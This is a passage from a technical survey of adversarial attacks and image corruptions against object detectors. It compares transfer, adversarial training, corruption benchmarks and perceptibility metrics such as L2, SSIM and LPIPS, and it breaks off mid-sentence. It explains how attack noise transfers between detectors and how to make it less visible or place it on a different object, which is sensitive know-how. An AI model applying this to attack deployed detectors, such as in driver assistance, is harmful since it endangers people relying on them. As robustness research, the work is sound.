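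The attack was also weaker in the retest on its own detector, leaving an mAP of 17.2%, compared with the 0.3% Chow and colleagues had reported. Winter and colleagues do not explain the difference, which could come from different settings or from how the programs saved and resized the images.

Resizing an attacked image can by itself remove most of the attack's effect. AFOG, an attack on transformer-based detectors that concentrates noise on vulnerable regions, resizes each image before computing the noise. DETR's mAP was 80.3% on unaltered photographs and 13.2% on the resized, attacked images, but it recovered to 66.6% when the attacked images were first returned to their original dimensions. The remaining loss of almost 14 points is small for noise that could change a pixel value by up to 30 grey levels.

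Shrinking an image averages neighbouring pixels. If one pixel is 30 levels too bright and the next is 30 too dark, averaging cancels the noise. A whole square that is 4 levels too bright stays too bright, so the blocks of Square Attack might survive resizing better than AFOG's noise, though nobody in these studies tested this. Surviving resizing matters for an attacker who can only supply an image file, because the detector's software usually resizes it, but not for one who can alter the image after that step.

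### Transfer to detectors the attacker has never seen

Winter and colleagues left TOG and AFOG out of their main benchmark because the noise was so fragile. They used newer attacks and tested the altered images on seven detectors. The table shows each detector's mAP loss as a percentage of its original mAP. The L2 values are estimated, assuming VOC photographs of 500 × 375 pixels.

| Attack and source of the noise | L2 | YOLOv3 | YOLOX | DETR | DINO |
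|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAA (ε = 30), YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN | 13/255 | 92.1 | 10.6 | 54.7 | 3.8 |
| EBAD (ε = 30), YOLOv3 | 16/255 | 74.5 | 12.1 | 53.9 | 4.5 |
| OSFD, YOLOv3 | 11/255 | 91.3 | 84.3 | 89.5 | 27.3 |
| OSFD, Mask R-CNN | not reported | 67.3 | 76.1 | 89.8 | 40.2 |
| PhantomSponges, YOLOv3 | 13/255 | 16.0 | 19.1 | 18.4 | 2.3 |

EBAD's noise is the largest by L2, but OSFD's transfers to other detectors far better. Most gradient attacks try to change the detector's final output, while OSFD distorts the features the network computes before it, suppressing the most important ones and amplifying others around them. This probably transfers better because detectors trained on the same kinds of photographs learn similar features, even if their output stages differ. OSFD took 44 seconds per image in the benchmark, compared with 17 for EBAD and 84 for CAA.

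OSFD also seems to add many boxes. Under this attack, YOLOv3 still found and labelled 25.6% of objects correctly, but its APloc, the precision score that ignores labels, was only 5.2%. The score could be that low with a quarter of the objects found only if false boxes ranked above many of the correct ones. A rough calculation gives about four false boxes for each correct one.

OSFD's measured L2 is a root-mean-square change of 11 grey levels, which the noise alone can't produce because OSFD limits every change to 7. Winter and colleagues measured L2 after resizing the images back to their original dimensions, so a good part of the figure must come from the resizing. The clearest result for transfer below BlackCAtt's limit of 10/255 comes from a weaker version of CAA (ε = 10), with an estimated L2 of about 6/255. It reduced DETR's mAP by 23.9%, YOLOX's by 3.8% and DINO's by 0.7%.

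DINO, a recent transformer-based detector, was by far the most resistant. CAA and EBAD reduced its mAP by less than 5%. Winter and colleagues conclude that current attacks fail to transfer to modern transformer-based detectors, and they report a 27.3% loss for DINO under OSFD. But their table also shows a 40.2% loss from noise made with Mask R-CNN.

That higher figure suggests a different explanation, which is that the noise may have transferred better because the detectors had related backbones (the part that turns the image into features). In this benchmark, Mask R-CNN and DINO both used backbones from the Swin family of transformers, while YOLOv3 used a conventional convolutional network. DETR's result also supports this explanation. DETR is a transformer-based detector too, but it had a convolutional backbone, and OSFD cut its mAP by around 90%. An attacker who built noise on a large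 Swin model might do still better against DINO. Winter and colleagues acknowledge that DINO's results are partly due to their never having used it to create the noise.

### Addition noise under an L2 limit

PhantomSponges is the only attack in the benchmark designed mainly to add objects, and it limits L2 directly. Its loss favors noise that keeps the original detections, sends more candidates to NMS, and reduces the overlap between candidates so that NMS deletes fewer. Winter and colleagues used the default limit of 70. If this is a plain L2 on pixel values from 0 to 1, it corresponds to about 16/255 on a 640 × 640 image, a little above the 13/255 estimated from their measurements.

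The noise lowered mAP by 10.9% to 19.1% on every detector except DINO. Average precision responds weakly to extra boxes, so these drops don't measure how many objects the detectors invented. YOLOX, FCOS and DETR lost slightly more mAP than YOLOv3, even though the noise was made for YOLOv3 and DETR doesn't use NMS. Much of the loss may therefore come simply from the picture being noisier. A comparison with plain noise of the same L2 size would have been useful, as would a count of new boxes.

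### Disturbing one object to hide another

All of these attacks can place noise on the object itself. In *On Feasibility of Intent Obfuscating Attacks* (2024), Li and Shafto changed one object to disrupt a different one whose box did not overlap with it. Their concern was legal, since somebody who puts a strange sticker on a bench can claim it is art, even if it was meant to make a car miss a nearby stop sign.

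One attack uses TOG's method with a small change to the target. To make the detector miss an object, it deletes that object from the detector's list of predictions and treats the rest as the correct answer. It then computes noise that moves the detector's output towards this answer but alters only the pixels inside another object's box. In one example, noise on a sandwich made YOLOv3 miss a bottle. In another, noise on a sink made SSD label an oven as a microwave, with a confidence of 0.96.

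Li and Shafto tested five detectors on COCO, with 4,000 images for each combination of detector, attack and number of steps. The attack succeeded on all five. Success was more likely when the detector had low confidence in the target, when the altered object was large and when that object was close to the target. Choosing pairs that combined these factors raised the success rates further. When they altered a square of background instead of an object, a larger square and a shorter distance to the target also helped.

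These results show that distant noise can remove a detection, but not that a small change is enough. The main experiment only required pixel values to stay between black and white. If noise covers 10% of an image and typically changes pixels by half the brightness scale, its normalised L2 is 40/255. Li and Shafto repeated the experiment with changes of at most 5% of the brightness scale, which limits the L2 over the same area to 4/255.

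The effect of object size is also hard to separate from that of L2. With the same limit on each pixel, doubling the altered area allows an L2 that is √2 times as large. Noise might therefore be easier to hide in a larger object simply because the object has room for more of it. Testing this would require weakening the noise as the area grows, to keep L2 constant.

In *Exploring the Vulnerability of Single Shot Module in Object Detectors*, Li, Bian and colleagues (2019) added faint noise to a few patches of background. They attributed its effect to the receptive field, the area of the image that a candidate's score depends on. This area grows with each stage of a convolutional network and becomes much larger than the object.

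Li and colleagues' method chooses the position and shape of the patches as well as the noise inside them. It minimises three losses together. The first raises the score of the strongest wrong class for each correct detection. In a region proposal network, which only distinguishes objects from background, that wrong class is "background", so the object disappears. The second loss shifts correct boxes out of place, and the third raises the scores of objects in areas where there are none. The method requires a minimum peak signal-to-noise ratio, which is an L2 limit in different units.

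They tested the method on 13 detectors and report that it reduced correct detections and greatly increased false ones. In their illustration, Faster R-CNN missed real objects and reported a television in the background with a confidence of 0.975. Like Li and Shafto's attack, this one needs gradients, so both studies describe what is possible with full access to the model. Navaratnarajah and colleagues found that cruder changes, single edits outside the bounding box, sometimes work too.

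### Training detectors on attacked images

Adversarial training adds attacked images to a detector's training data, with the correct boxes and labels. Winter and colleagues took YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN detectors trained on COCO and trained them further on attacked VOC photographs. The table gives YOLOv3's mAP in per cent. The OSFD column uses noise made with YOLOv3.

| Further training on | Unaltered | CAA (ε = 30) | EBAD (ε = 50) | OSFD | PhantomSponges |
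|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.8 | 6.0 | 18.1 | 6.6 | 63.7 |
| Unaltered images | 75.8 | 17.1 | 28.1 | 8.3 | 63.9 |
| PhantomSponges | 74.1 | 35.4 | 36.2 | 27.3 | 73.0 |
| EBAD (ε = 50) | 68.7 | 66.8 | 66.0 | 49.4 | 64.7 |
| OSFD | 73.5 | 65.1 | 53.5 | 69.1 | 65.4 |
| 75% OSFD, 25% EBAD (ε = 50) | 73.0 | 69.6 | 64.8 | 68.9 | 67.4 |

Training on images with OSFD noise recovered most of the mAP lost to CAA, EBAD and OSFD itself, but lowered mAP on unaltered images by 2.3 points. It recovered little of the smaller loss under PhantomSponges, where mAP rose only from 63.7% to 65.4%. Replacing a quarter of the training images with ones carrying strong EBAD noise gave a better balance, with a drop of 2.8 points on unaltered images. With the same mixture, Faster R-CNN lost more on unaltered images, falling from 79.3% to 74.3% mAP, while its mAP under OSFD noise made for it rose from 3.4%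 to 65.8%.

Winter and colleagues recommend training entirely on attacked images. They cite YOLOv3's mAP under OSFD, which was 23.0% when a quarter of the training images contained CAA noise and 53.0% when all of them did. This example is unfavourable to mixed data. With OSFD noise in a quarter of the images, the detector reached 64.1% under OSFD, only five points below the detector trained entirely on OSFD images. Differences of a point or two on unaltered images may not mean much, because training on half OSFD images gave a lower score on them (71.8%) than training on OSFD alone.

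A more serious concern is that the attacks may not have been updated for the retrained detectors. Winter and colleagues describe testing these detectors against the same set of attacks, but not computing new noise for each set of weights. The row for unaltered images suggests that they didn't, because ordinary further training almost tripled mAP under CAA, from 6.0% to 17.1%. Winter and colleagues attribute such gains to training on photographs more like those in the test. In the TOG retest, however, noise made for one set of weights lost most of its effect on another, which could also explain the gains. If the noise wasn't recomputed, an attacker with access to the retrained detector could probably do more damage than the table suggests.

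The benchmark also has no attack designed only to remove objects, because Winter and colleagues found no recent one with public code. Their results therefore don't show how well adversarial training protects against removal noise like TOG's.

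## Noise and blur applied to whole datasets at rising strength

The attacks in the previous section fit their noise to one detector and usually to one photograph. A corruption test applies the same kind of damage to every image in a dataset, whatever the image shows, and repeats this at several strengths. The damage imitates the effects of fog, camera shake or a poor sensor. The experimenter then measures how much the detector's average precision drops.

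### Fifteen corruptions at five severities

*Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues, 2019) adapted this design from an earlier benchmark for image classifiers. It applied 15 corruptions, divided into noise, blur, weather and digital effects, at five severities each to Pascal VOC, COCO and Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes. This gives 75 corrupted versions of each test set. Mean performance under corruption (mPC) is the unweighted mean of the detector's average precision over all 75. Dividing mPC by the average precision on unaltered images gives the relative performance under corruption (rPC).

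Faster R-CNN had an rPC of 60% on Pascal VOC, 50% on COCO and 33% on Cityscapes, which contains many small objects. Because rPC is an average across corruptions, a value of 50% could mean that every corruption halved the detector's average precision, or that half of them had no effect and the rest reduced it to zero.

### Equal severity is not equal L2

Michaelis and colleagues also checked whether larger pixel changes do more harm, measuring size by root-mean-square error, which is equivalent to normalised L2. Across the corruptions applied to Pascal VOC, Faster R-CNN tended to do slightly better under larger changes (a correlation of 0.45). Fog and brightness changes alter every pixel but leave local structure intact, so they have a large L2 and do comparatively little damage. Impulse noise changes only a few pixels, so its L2 is small, but it harms detection drastically.

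The structural similarity score predicted the damage slightly better. Detectors kept more of their precision on images that scored as more similar to the originals, with a correlation of 0.48. If each correlation rests on 15 points, one per corruption, neither is strong enough to rule out chance at the usual 5% level. The safer conclusion is that L2 failed to predict the damage.

The L2 size of a blur at a given severity level varies between pictures, because blur changes only the detail in a picture. If a Gaussian blur has a standard deviation of σ pixels and a straight edge has a contrast of h grey levels, the squared changes along the edge add up to about 0.23h²σ per pixel of its length. The table applies this to a plain square object, 128 pixels wide and 80 grey levels brighter than its background, in a 640 × 640 image. The fence in the table has stripes four pixels wide that alternate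 between grey levels 100 and 140 and fill the picture.

| Picture | Noise, standard deviation 10 grey levels | Blur, standard deviation 3 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudless sky | 10/255 | 0 |
| One plain square object | 10/255 | 2.4/255 |
| Striped fence | 10/255 | 19/255 |

The L2 of noise also grows faster than that of blur. Doubling the strength of the noise doubles its L2, but the blur around the square object has to become four times as wide for its L2 to double. Two corruptions that started at the same L2 would therefore differ in L2 at higher severities, so a benchmark that reports "severity 3" for both noise and blur is using two separate scales.

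### Which corruptions hurt most

*Robust Onion* (Pathak, Karuppasamy and colleagues, 2026) has the most detailed recent results. It tests 45 versions of six open-vocabulary detectors, which look for whatever objects a text prompt names instead of a fixed list of classes. It concentrates on three corruptions: pixelation, which shrinks the image and enlarges it again; turbulence, which imitates the shimmer of hot air; and motion blur, which imitates movement during the exposure. The table shows mAP on COCO, in per cent, for a selection of the detectors.

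| Detector | Unaltered | Pixelation | Turbulence | Motion blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLIP-T | 46.6 | 26.2 | 18.1 | 29.6 |
| MM-GDINO-L | 53.0 | 37.6 | 28.5 | 38.5 |
| GLEE-Pro (final training stage) | 61.7 | 51.8 | 31.5 | 45.3 |
| YOLO-World, smallest | 37.5 | 5.3 | 6.8 | 20.3 |
| YOLO-World, largest | 47.5 | 12.6 | 14.3 | 29.9 |

Turbulence did the most damage to every model except the seven versions of YOLO-World, which pixelation hurt slightly more. Motion blur was usually the mildest, although pixelation did less damage to GLEE-Pro. This ranking holds only for the strengths that Pathak and colleagues chose. They didn't match the corruptions by L2, and a longer motion blur might have done more damage than the turbulence.

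Detectors with the same backbone lost similar shares of their precision, even when the rest of the design and the training data differed. GLEE comes with three backbones. After the final training stage, it kept 50% of its mAP under pixelation with a small convolutional backbone, 70% with a large Swin transformer and 84% with the still larger EVA-02. Michaelis and colleagues had similarly found that replacing the output stages of Faster R-CNN with more elaborate ones left the rPC on COCO at about 50%.

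Pathak and colleagues suggest that convolutional detectors are generally less robust than transformers. That can't fully explain why YOLO-World kept only 14% to 27% of its original performance under pixelation, since the convolutional version of GLEE kept far more. Mentioning the damage in the prompt hardly helped. In a test on captioned photographs, results stayed about the same when the captions mentioned low resolution.

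A weak detector can keep a larger share of its precision than a strong one and still be less precise on altered images. One version of the detector FIBER, fine-tuned to find objects from short descriptions, scored 15.5% on unaltered COCO images and 10.9% on pixelated ones, keeping 70% of its precision. The standard version fell from 49.5% to 30.8%, keeping 62%, but it scored almost three times as high as the fine-tuned version on the pixelated images.

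### Small objects go first, and neighbours merge

Pixelation shows why an object's size matters. At severity s, the software divides the image's height and width by 2^s, then enlarges it again. The detectors began to lose precision around severity 3, where one stored pixel replaces each 8 × 8 block. A 32 × 32 pixel traffic light then keeps 16 stored pixels, and a 96 × 96 pixel car keeps 144. At severity 5, the traffic light keeps one and the car nine.

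Detection of large objects (at least 96 × 96 pixels) was more robust than detection of small ones (32 × 32 or less) under all three corruptions. About 42% of the objects in COCO are small, compared with 10% in ODinW-13, a set of 13 specialised collections. At severity 4, detectors kept about 60% of their precision on ODinW-13, nearly twice the share they kept on COCO.

The number of objects per image also mattered. Detectors held up very well with one or two objects, but losses grew once there were more than three and levelled off at around ten. This also favours ODinW-13, where about half the images contain a single object, compared with 12% in COCO. Overlap between objects made hardly any difference, which Pathak and colleagues call counterintuitive. Small objects and crowded scenes often occur together, and the published comparisons look at one factor at a time, so they don't show how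 much crowding matters among objects of equal size.

In crowded pictures, the detectors sometimes drew one large box around several objects. Pathak and colleagues show this with FIBER on crowded ODinW-13 images and with GLIP at rising levels of pixelation, where GLIP began merging objects at a lower severity than it began missing small ones. A likely reason is that the gaps between neighbours disappear once they are narrower than a pixelation block. The researchers give examples but do not count how often merging happened.

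A merged box counts as both a removal and an addition. If four sheep of equal size stand side by side and the detector draws one box around all of them, the box has an IoU of 0.25 with each sheep, so it matches none at the usual threshold of 0.5. The result is scored as four missed sheep and one false detection, even though the label "sheep" is correct and the box is in the right place.

### Random noise and attacks on one scale

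Corruption tests rarely include optimised noise, and attack papers often leave out random noise of the same size. Görnhardt, Bartels and colleagues (2026) tested both on the same detectors in *Adversarial Attack and Disturbance Detection by Hadamard-Coded Output Representations for Object Detection*. They mainly aimed to build a warning system for disturbed images. They trained the detector to output a string of bits for each object instead of class scores, where the strings for any two classes differ in half of their bits. Predicted bits that contradict each other suggest a disturbed image.

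They define the strength of a change as the square root of its expected mean squared pixel change, which is again the normalised L2. Their formula uses pixel values from 0 to 1, but the strengths run from 0.25 to 16, so the strengths must be in grey levels. *Improved Noise and Attack Robustness for Semantic Segmentation by Using Multi-Task Training* (Klingner, Bär and Fingscheidt, 2020), which introduced the scale, also uses grey levels. A strength of 4 is therefore a normalised L2 of 4/255. For Gaussian noise, the strength is the standard deviation.

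The strength of salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, depends on the picture. In an image with a mean brightness of 0.45 and a standard deviation of 0.22, noise of strength 4 changes about 335 of the 409,600 pixels. Gaussian noise of the same strength changes almost every pixel by a few grey levels.

The attacks were the four versions of TOG, which remove objects, add them, change labels or raise the overall loss without a specific target. Görnhardt and colleagues capped the change in each pixel value at the stated strength, so the L2 of an attack was at most that strength and probably somewhat less. Any bias in the comparison would therefore favour the random noise.

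On Pascal VOC, all four attacks substantially lowered Faster R-CNN's average precision at strengths of 2 and below, and reduced it to near zero from strength 4. Neither kind of random noise caused a measurable loss up to strength 2, but both lowered average precision from strength 4. On BDD100K, a collection of driving scenes, random noise had no effect up to strength 4 and a slight effect at 8 and 16, while the attacks again did more damage as they grew stronger.

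At a normalised L2 of 2/255, random noise left the detector's average precision intact, while noise aligned with the gradients removed much of it. This directly shows that L2 size alone is a poor predictor of how harmful a change is. The experiment can't test the full gap that the linear model predicts, because the strongest setting is only 64 times the weakest.

Random changes of equal L2 size also differ in how much harm they do. On Pascal VOC, salt-and-pepper noise did more harm than Gaussian noise, consistent with what Michaelis and colleagues reported about impulse noise. But Gaussian noise did more harm when Görnhardt and colleagues tested a network that labels each pixel of a street scene.

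The losses from strength 4 are another reason to doubt BlackCAtt's plain-noise baseline, which removed only 0.04% of YOLO's detections under a limit of 10/255. The detectors and images differ, so the losses don't prove an error. Average precision can also stay almost the same while individual detections change, because weak noise can push one borderline detection below the confidence threshold and lift another above it.

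The warning system detected additions much better than removals. On Pascal VOC, it gave an image with addition noise a higher alarm score than an unaltered image in 94.7% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. The figure was 70.6% for removal noise and 50.2% for Gaussian noise. When set to flag 5% of unaltered images, the system flagged only 1.7% of removal attacks. Görnhardt and colleagues explain that a removal attack makes the detector more confident that an object is background, which leaves little evidence for a system that inspects predicted objects.

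### Misses and false detections behind the same score

Michaelis, Pathak, Görnhardt and their colleagues all score detectors by average precision, so their noise and blur results don't show whether detectors missed objects or invented them. For example, all four TOG attacks lowered average precision by similar amounts on Pascal VOC, although one removes all the boxes and another adds many false ones.

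Different failures can produce the same average precision. Suppose a car park contains ten cars and a detector finds them all in the original picture. After blurring, it finds five cars and reports nothing else, which gives an average precision of about 50%. After noise is added to the original picture instead, it finds all ten cars but also reports ten false ones. If false and correct boxes alternate in the confidence ranking, starting with a false one, half of the boxes up to and including each correct one are correct, so the average precision is again 50%. A driver-assistance system would fail to brake for the missed cars and would brake unnecessarily for the false ones.

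Pathak and colleagues' pictures show missed objects, invented objects and wrong labels, but there are too few pictures to give rates. Researchers already have the boxes for every corrupted image, so to get rates they would only need to fix a confidence threshold and count the missed objects and false boxes at each severity. If they also reported the L2 size of the change to each image, readers could see how many errors of each kind a corruption causes for a given amount of change.

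### Real weather and deliberate damage

With synthetic corruption, researchers can test a detector on the same scene with and without the damage, which is a clear advantage over using real bad weather. In Pathak and colleagues' tests on BDD100K, GLIP-T scored 46.6% on foggy photographs and 43.4% on partly cloudy ones. Fog is unlikely to help a detector, but the foggy photographs showed different scenes, which may have contained easier objects.

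Michaelis and colleagues looked for similar losses in real driving scenes. A Faster R-CNN trained on clear-weather photographs scored 27.8% in clear weather, 27.6% in rain and 23.6% in snow. They caution that many of the "rainy" pictures show little more than a wet road. A detector trained on daytime images lost more in the dark, falling from 30.0% by day to 21.5% at night. Realistic artificial fog on Cityscapes lowered average precision from 36.4% to 30.2%, 25.1% and 18.7% as it thickened. Adding copies of the training images repainted in the style of random artworks improved results in snow, at night and in fog, as well as on the synthetic corruptions, which is reasonable evidence that the synthetic tests measure something relevant to ordinary driving.

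Benchmark averages are a poor guide to what an attacker could do, even with only blur or random noise. A benchmark applies each corruption to the whole image and averages the results over thousands of photographs. An attacker can blur only a pedestrian, which makes the L2 change much smaller, and needs just one setting that works on one picture. If each of the benchmark's 75 settings removed a different 1% of detections, the average loss would be 1%, but an attacker who could choose the setting for each object could remove 75%. Counting the objects that disappear under at least one setting would better estimate this risk.

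## How well the L2 norm predicts what people notice

Researchers limit the L2 size of a change partly to keep it hard to see. L2 is a rough guide to visibility because it adds up squared pixel differences regardless of where they are or what the picture shows there. Structural similarity (SSIM) and LPIPS take more of this into account, and papers that report them alongside L2 show where the measures disagree.

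### Changes that L2 cannot tell apart

A black square 50 pixels wide and noise with a standard deviation of 10 grey levels have the same normalised L2, 10/255, when added to a plain mid-grey image of 640 × 640 pixels. The square is easy to see, but the noise looks like a faint grain.

Scattering the 2,500 black pixels over the image would turn the square into fine specks. L0, L2 and L∞ would stay the same, because they don't depend on where the changed pixels are.

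A change can also have a large L2 and be nearly impossible to see. Hardly anyone would notice a striped fence moving sideways by one pixel, for example. But if the stripes are four pixels wide and alternate between grey levels 100 and 140, the move changes a quarter of the pixels by 40 levels. The L2 is then 20/255, twice the limit in BlackCAtt's main experiment.

Doubts about norms are almost as old as research on adversarial noise. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) notes that how large a change looks to a person depends on the number of pixels changed as well as the largest change to any one pixel. It prefers L2 to L∞ partly for this reason, but says the choice matters little in practice. *D-square-B* (2020), on natural-looking attacks, cites a 2018 paper by Sharif, Bauer and Reiter on whether Lp norms, the family that includes L2 and L∞,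 are suitable for creating and preventing adversarial examples.

In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) shows a handwritten 7 and 9 with a plain L2 distance of only 3.21, which is a normalised L2 of 29/255 if the images are the usual 28 × 28 pixels. Under L0 and L2, a noisy copy of a digit was further from the original than a digit of a different class. L∞ did better in this example, because a tight limit on how much each pixel can change prevents new strokes. But the example is about whether a change preserves the correct label, which even an obvious change can do.

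### Structural similarity

SSIM compares two images one small window at a time. For windows x and y, the score is

SSIM = (2μₓμᵧ + C₁)(2σₓᵧ + C₂) / ((μₓ² + μᵧ² + C₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + C₂))

Here μ is a window's mean brightness, σ² is its variance and σₓᵧ is the covariance of the two windows. The constants C₁ and C₂, usually about 6.5 and 58.5 for pixel values up to 255, keep the score stable in dark or flat areas. The image's score is the average over all windows, and identical images score 1.

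The formula gives approximately these scores for two changes, both with an L2 of 10/255, in windows with a mean brightness of 128.

| Change | Clear sky (no texture) | Grass (standard deviation 40) |
|---|---|---|
| Noise, standard deviation 10 | 0.37 | 0.97 |
| Every pixel 10 levels brighter | 0.997 | 0.997 |

Noise is easier to see in a clear sky than in grass, and SSIM reflects this because it compares the noise with the texture already there. Brightening the sky and the grass evenly leaves their structure intact and barely affects the SSIM score.

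### LPIPS and the judgements behind it

LPIPS compares images by their features in a neural network trained to classify photographs, usually AlexNet, VGG or SqueezeNet. Both images go through the network. At several layers (five for VGG16, according to *AEROBLADE* (2024)), the software takes the list of feature values at each position and scales it to length 1. It then subtracts one image's list from the other's, multiplies each difference by a learned weight, and adds up the squares. Finally, it averages the results over all positions in a layer and adds the layers together. *E-LPIPS* (2019) writes this as

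LPIPS(x, y) = Σₗ (1 / HₗWₗ) Σᵢⱼ ‖wₗ ⊙ (x̂ˡᵢⱼ − ŷˡᵢⱼ)‖²

where Hₗ and Wₗ are the height and width of layer l, x̂ and ŷ are the scaled features and wₗ holds the weights.

For example, suppose a position has two features with values 3 and 4, which become 0.6 and 0.8 after scaling. If an edit swaps them, the differences are 0.2 and −0.2, and with weights of 1 this position contributes 0.08. If the edit doubles both values instead, the scaled features stay the same and the position contributes nothing.

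*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (Zhang, Isola and colleagues, 2018) introduced LPIPS and BAPPS, a large collection of human judgements. In a two-alternative forced choice, a viewer sees an original image and two altered versions, and picks the version that looks closer to the original. LPIPS uses the weights that make it agree with these choices as often as possible.

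On this collection, network features predicted the viewers' choices much better than SSIM or the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR). PSNR is the normalised L2 on a decibel scale, so it ranks two altered versions of an image exactly as L2 does. The result is therefore direct evidence that L2 predicts viewers' judgements less well than network features do. Zhang and colleagues also found this advantage across different network designs, even in networks trained without labels.

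The judgements concern which of two changes is larger, so they don't establish a score below which a change becomes invisible. They were also made on small patches. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Texture Transfer for Single Image Super-resolution* (2018) gives the patch size as 64 × 64 pixels and cuts its own images into patches of that size before computing LPIPS. Someone looking at a whole photograph may miss a change that would be easy to see in a small patch.

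### Measurements on four kinds of attack noise

Winter and colleagues measured L2, L∞, SSIM and the AlexNet version of LPIPS for the attacks in their benchmark. The table gives the LPIPS averages they discuss. The L2 values for OSFD and CAA are the estimates given earlier. Those for EBAD follow from its cap on L∞, because the root-mean-square change can't exceed the largest change.

| Attack | L∞ | L2 | LPIPS |
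|---|---|---|---|
| EBAD (ε = 10) | 10 | at most 10/255 | 0.11 |
| OSFD, made with YOLOv3 | 7 | 11/255 | 0.19 |
| CAA (ε = 30) | no overall cap | 13/255 | 0.31 |
| EBAD (ε = 50) | 50 | at most 50/255 | 0.62 |

OSFD had the lowest L∞ in the benchmark, but its LPIPS was nearly double that of EBAD at ε = 10. Winter and colleagues use this as their main evidence that L∞ fails to predict visibility, and say OSFD's noise is clearly not the hardest to see.

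The comparison puts L∞ at a disadvantage, though, because Winter and colleagues measured OSFD's L∞ before resizing the images back, but its LPIPS and L2 afterwards. An image with a root-mean-square change of 11 grey levels must contain at least one change of 11 or more. After resizing, OSFD's L∞ was therefore probably above EBAD's 10, in which case L∞ and LPIPS would have ranked the two attacks the same way.

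OSFD could also have a higher LPIPS because it targets a detector's internal features, and LPIPS measures distortion of a classifier's internal features. If the two networks have learned similar features, LPIPS may overstate how visible OSFD's noise is.

L2 followed LPIPS more closely than L∞ did, and Winter and colleagues suggest that L2 may be the better norm for limiting attacks. But all the attacks in the benchmark can alter the entire image. When changes are of a similar kind, a stronger one raises both L2 and LPIPS, so the two measures should largely agree. The result is therefore little evidence of how well they agree on localised edits, such as a blacked-out square.

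Winter and colleagues also inspected the altered images. Attacks with an average LPIPS below 0.2 were hard to see, while those above 0.3 left visible artefacts. The team describes this as a purely empirical observation and says that finding a proper threshold would take an in-depth study. Researchers could show viewers an original and its altered version in random order and ask which one is altered. Viewers who were right only half the time would be guessing. Viewing conditions would matter too, since Winter and colleagues recommend enlarging their printed examples to 300%.

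Scores vary widely between images, which the averages don't show. For CAA at ε = 30, LPIPS had a mean of 0.31 and a standard deviation of 0.13. If the scores follow a bell curve, about a fifth of the images were below 0.2 and just over half were above 0.3. The same attack at the same setting can therefore be hard to see in one photograph and obvious in another. Winter and colleagues recommend judging visibility image by image.

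### Equal L2, different LPIPS

In the BlackCAtt experiments, Navaratnarajah and colleagues attacked YOLO with Sparse-RS, allowing it to change either any pixel or only those in the minimal sufficient pixel set. Successful changes had the same L0 (0.5%) and almost the same average L2 (about 10/255) in both cases, but very different average LPIPS.

| Outcome | LPIPS, any pixel | LPIPS, pixel set only |
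|---|---|---|
| Removal | 0.241 | 0.065 |
| Label change | 0.218 | 0.066 |
| Addition | 0.223 | 0.059 |

Confining the changes to the pixel set cut LPIPS by a factor of 3.3 to 3.8 without changing L0 or L2. The averages cover only successful attacks, so the two columns don't come from exactly the same photographs, but this difference is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

A better explanation is that LPIPS averages over positions. If the changed pixels are spread evenly over the image, there is one in roughly every 14 × 14 block, so they disturb features almost everywhere. If they are confined to a small region, the features in most of the image stay intact.

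This doesn't prove that the confined changes are harder for people to see. Each altered pixel value changes by about 148 grey levels, and the changes cluster on or near the object, where people are likely to look. An image can also have a low average LPIPS and still contain a conspicuous patch. Suppose the set covers 7% of the image, about the share that Square Attack changed when confined to it, and features elsewhere barely change. An LPIPS of 0.065 for the whole image would then correspond to about 0.9 within the set, which is worse than the 0.62 of EBAD's strongest noise. Features near the set would change too, so the true local figure is probably lower.

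LPIPS can also differ between two changes that both cover almost the entire image. Successful additions by Square Attack and Parallel Rectangle Flip altered about 99% of the pixels, with an L2 of 3.9/255 and 4.0/255 respectively. LPIPS was 0.029 for Square Attack and 0.083 for Parallel Rectangle Flip. The difference probably comes from the pattern of the noise, since its size and extent were nearly the same.

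### Attacks designed to be hard to see

Most gradient attacks cap the noise and then use as much as the cap allows. LGP, which Li, Xu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Towards Generic and Controllable Attacks Against Object Detection*, includes visibility in the optimisation by minimising the sum of two losses. The attack loss falls as the detector stops detecting the objects, and the distance loss rises with the difference from the original image.

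The distance loss uses a map of weights that penalises noise less on objects than on background. At a point inside an object's box, the weight is the distance from the centre of the box divided by the length of its diagonal, so it is 0 at the centre and 0.5 at the corners. LGP extends this rule to an area 1.5 times as wide and high as the box, where the corners have a weight of 0.75, and gives the rest of the background a weight of 1. It updates the map at each step so that the lower weights apply only to objects it has yet to hide.

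Using a mask to keep LGP from adding noise to the background weakened the attack, as the linear model predicts. One detector for aerial photographs had an mAP of 19.0% under LGP with the mask and 4.0% without the mask.

Li and colleagues compare the visibility of LGP and TOG's removal noise on COCO using three measures. PSNR-B is PSNR with an extra penalty for visible block edges, and higher is better. IW-SSIM is a version of SSIM that gives more weight to windows with more information, and their table presents it so that lower is better. FID compares the statistics of network features across two collections of images, and lower is better.

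| Detector | Attack | PSNR-B (dB) | IW-SSIM | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | TOG | 39.2 | 0.40 | 1.70 |
| Faster R-CNN | LGP, 50 steps | 40.7 | 0.52 | 1.96 |
| Faster R-CNN | LGP, 150 steps | 43.6 | 0.18 | 1.00 |
| RepPoints | TOG | 39.2 | 0.39 | 1.5 |
| RepPoints | LGP, 50 steps | 41.1 | 0.67 | 2.3 |
| RepPoints | LGP, 150 steps | 41.7 | 0.53 | 2.2 |

Whether the LGP or TOG attack appears less visible depends on the measure. At its default of 50 steps, LGP scored better than TOG on PSNR-B for both detectors, Faster R-CNN and RepPoints, but worse on IW-SSIM and FID. With 150 steps, LGP scored better on all three measures for Faster R-CNN, but still worse on two of them for RepPoints. The L2 sizes implied by PSNR-B are small in every case, between about 1.7/255 and 2.8/255.

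Li and colleagues take an average FID below 2.5 as a sign that the noise is imperceptible. FID is a poor basis for that claim because it describes whole collections of images. It could still be low if the noise were obvious in a few photographs and absent from the rest.

Pham, Vuong and colleagues (2024), in *Distortion-Aware Adversarial Attacks on Bounding Boxes of Object Detectors*, let the attacker choose how much distortion to accept. Their program repeatedly adds noise along the gradient, but only inside the boxes that the detector still reports. It stops when the distortion reaches a chosen level or when the attack reaches a chosen success rate. They define distortion as 1 minus the normalised cross-correlation, which measures how closely the pixel values of the two images rise and fall together:

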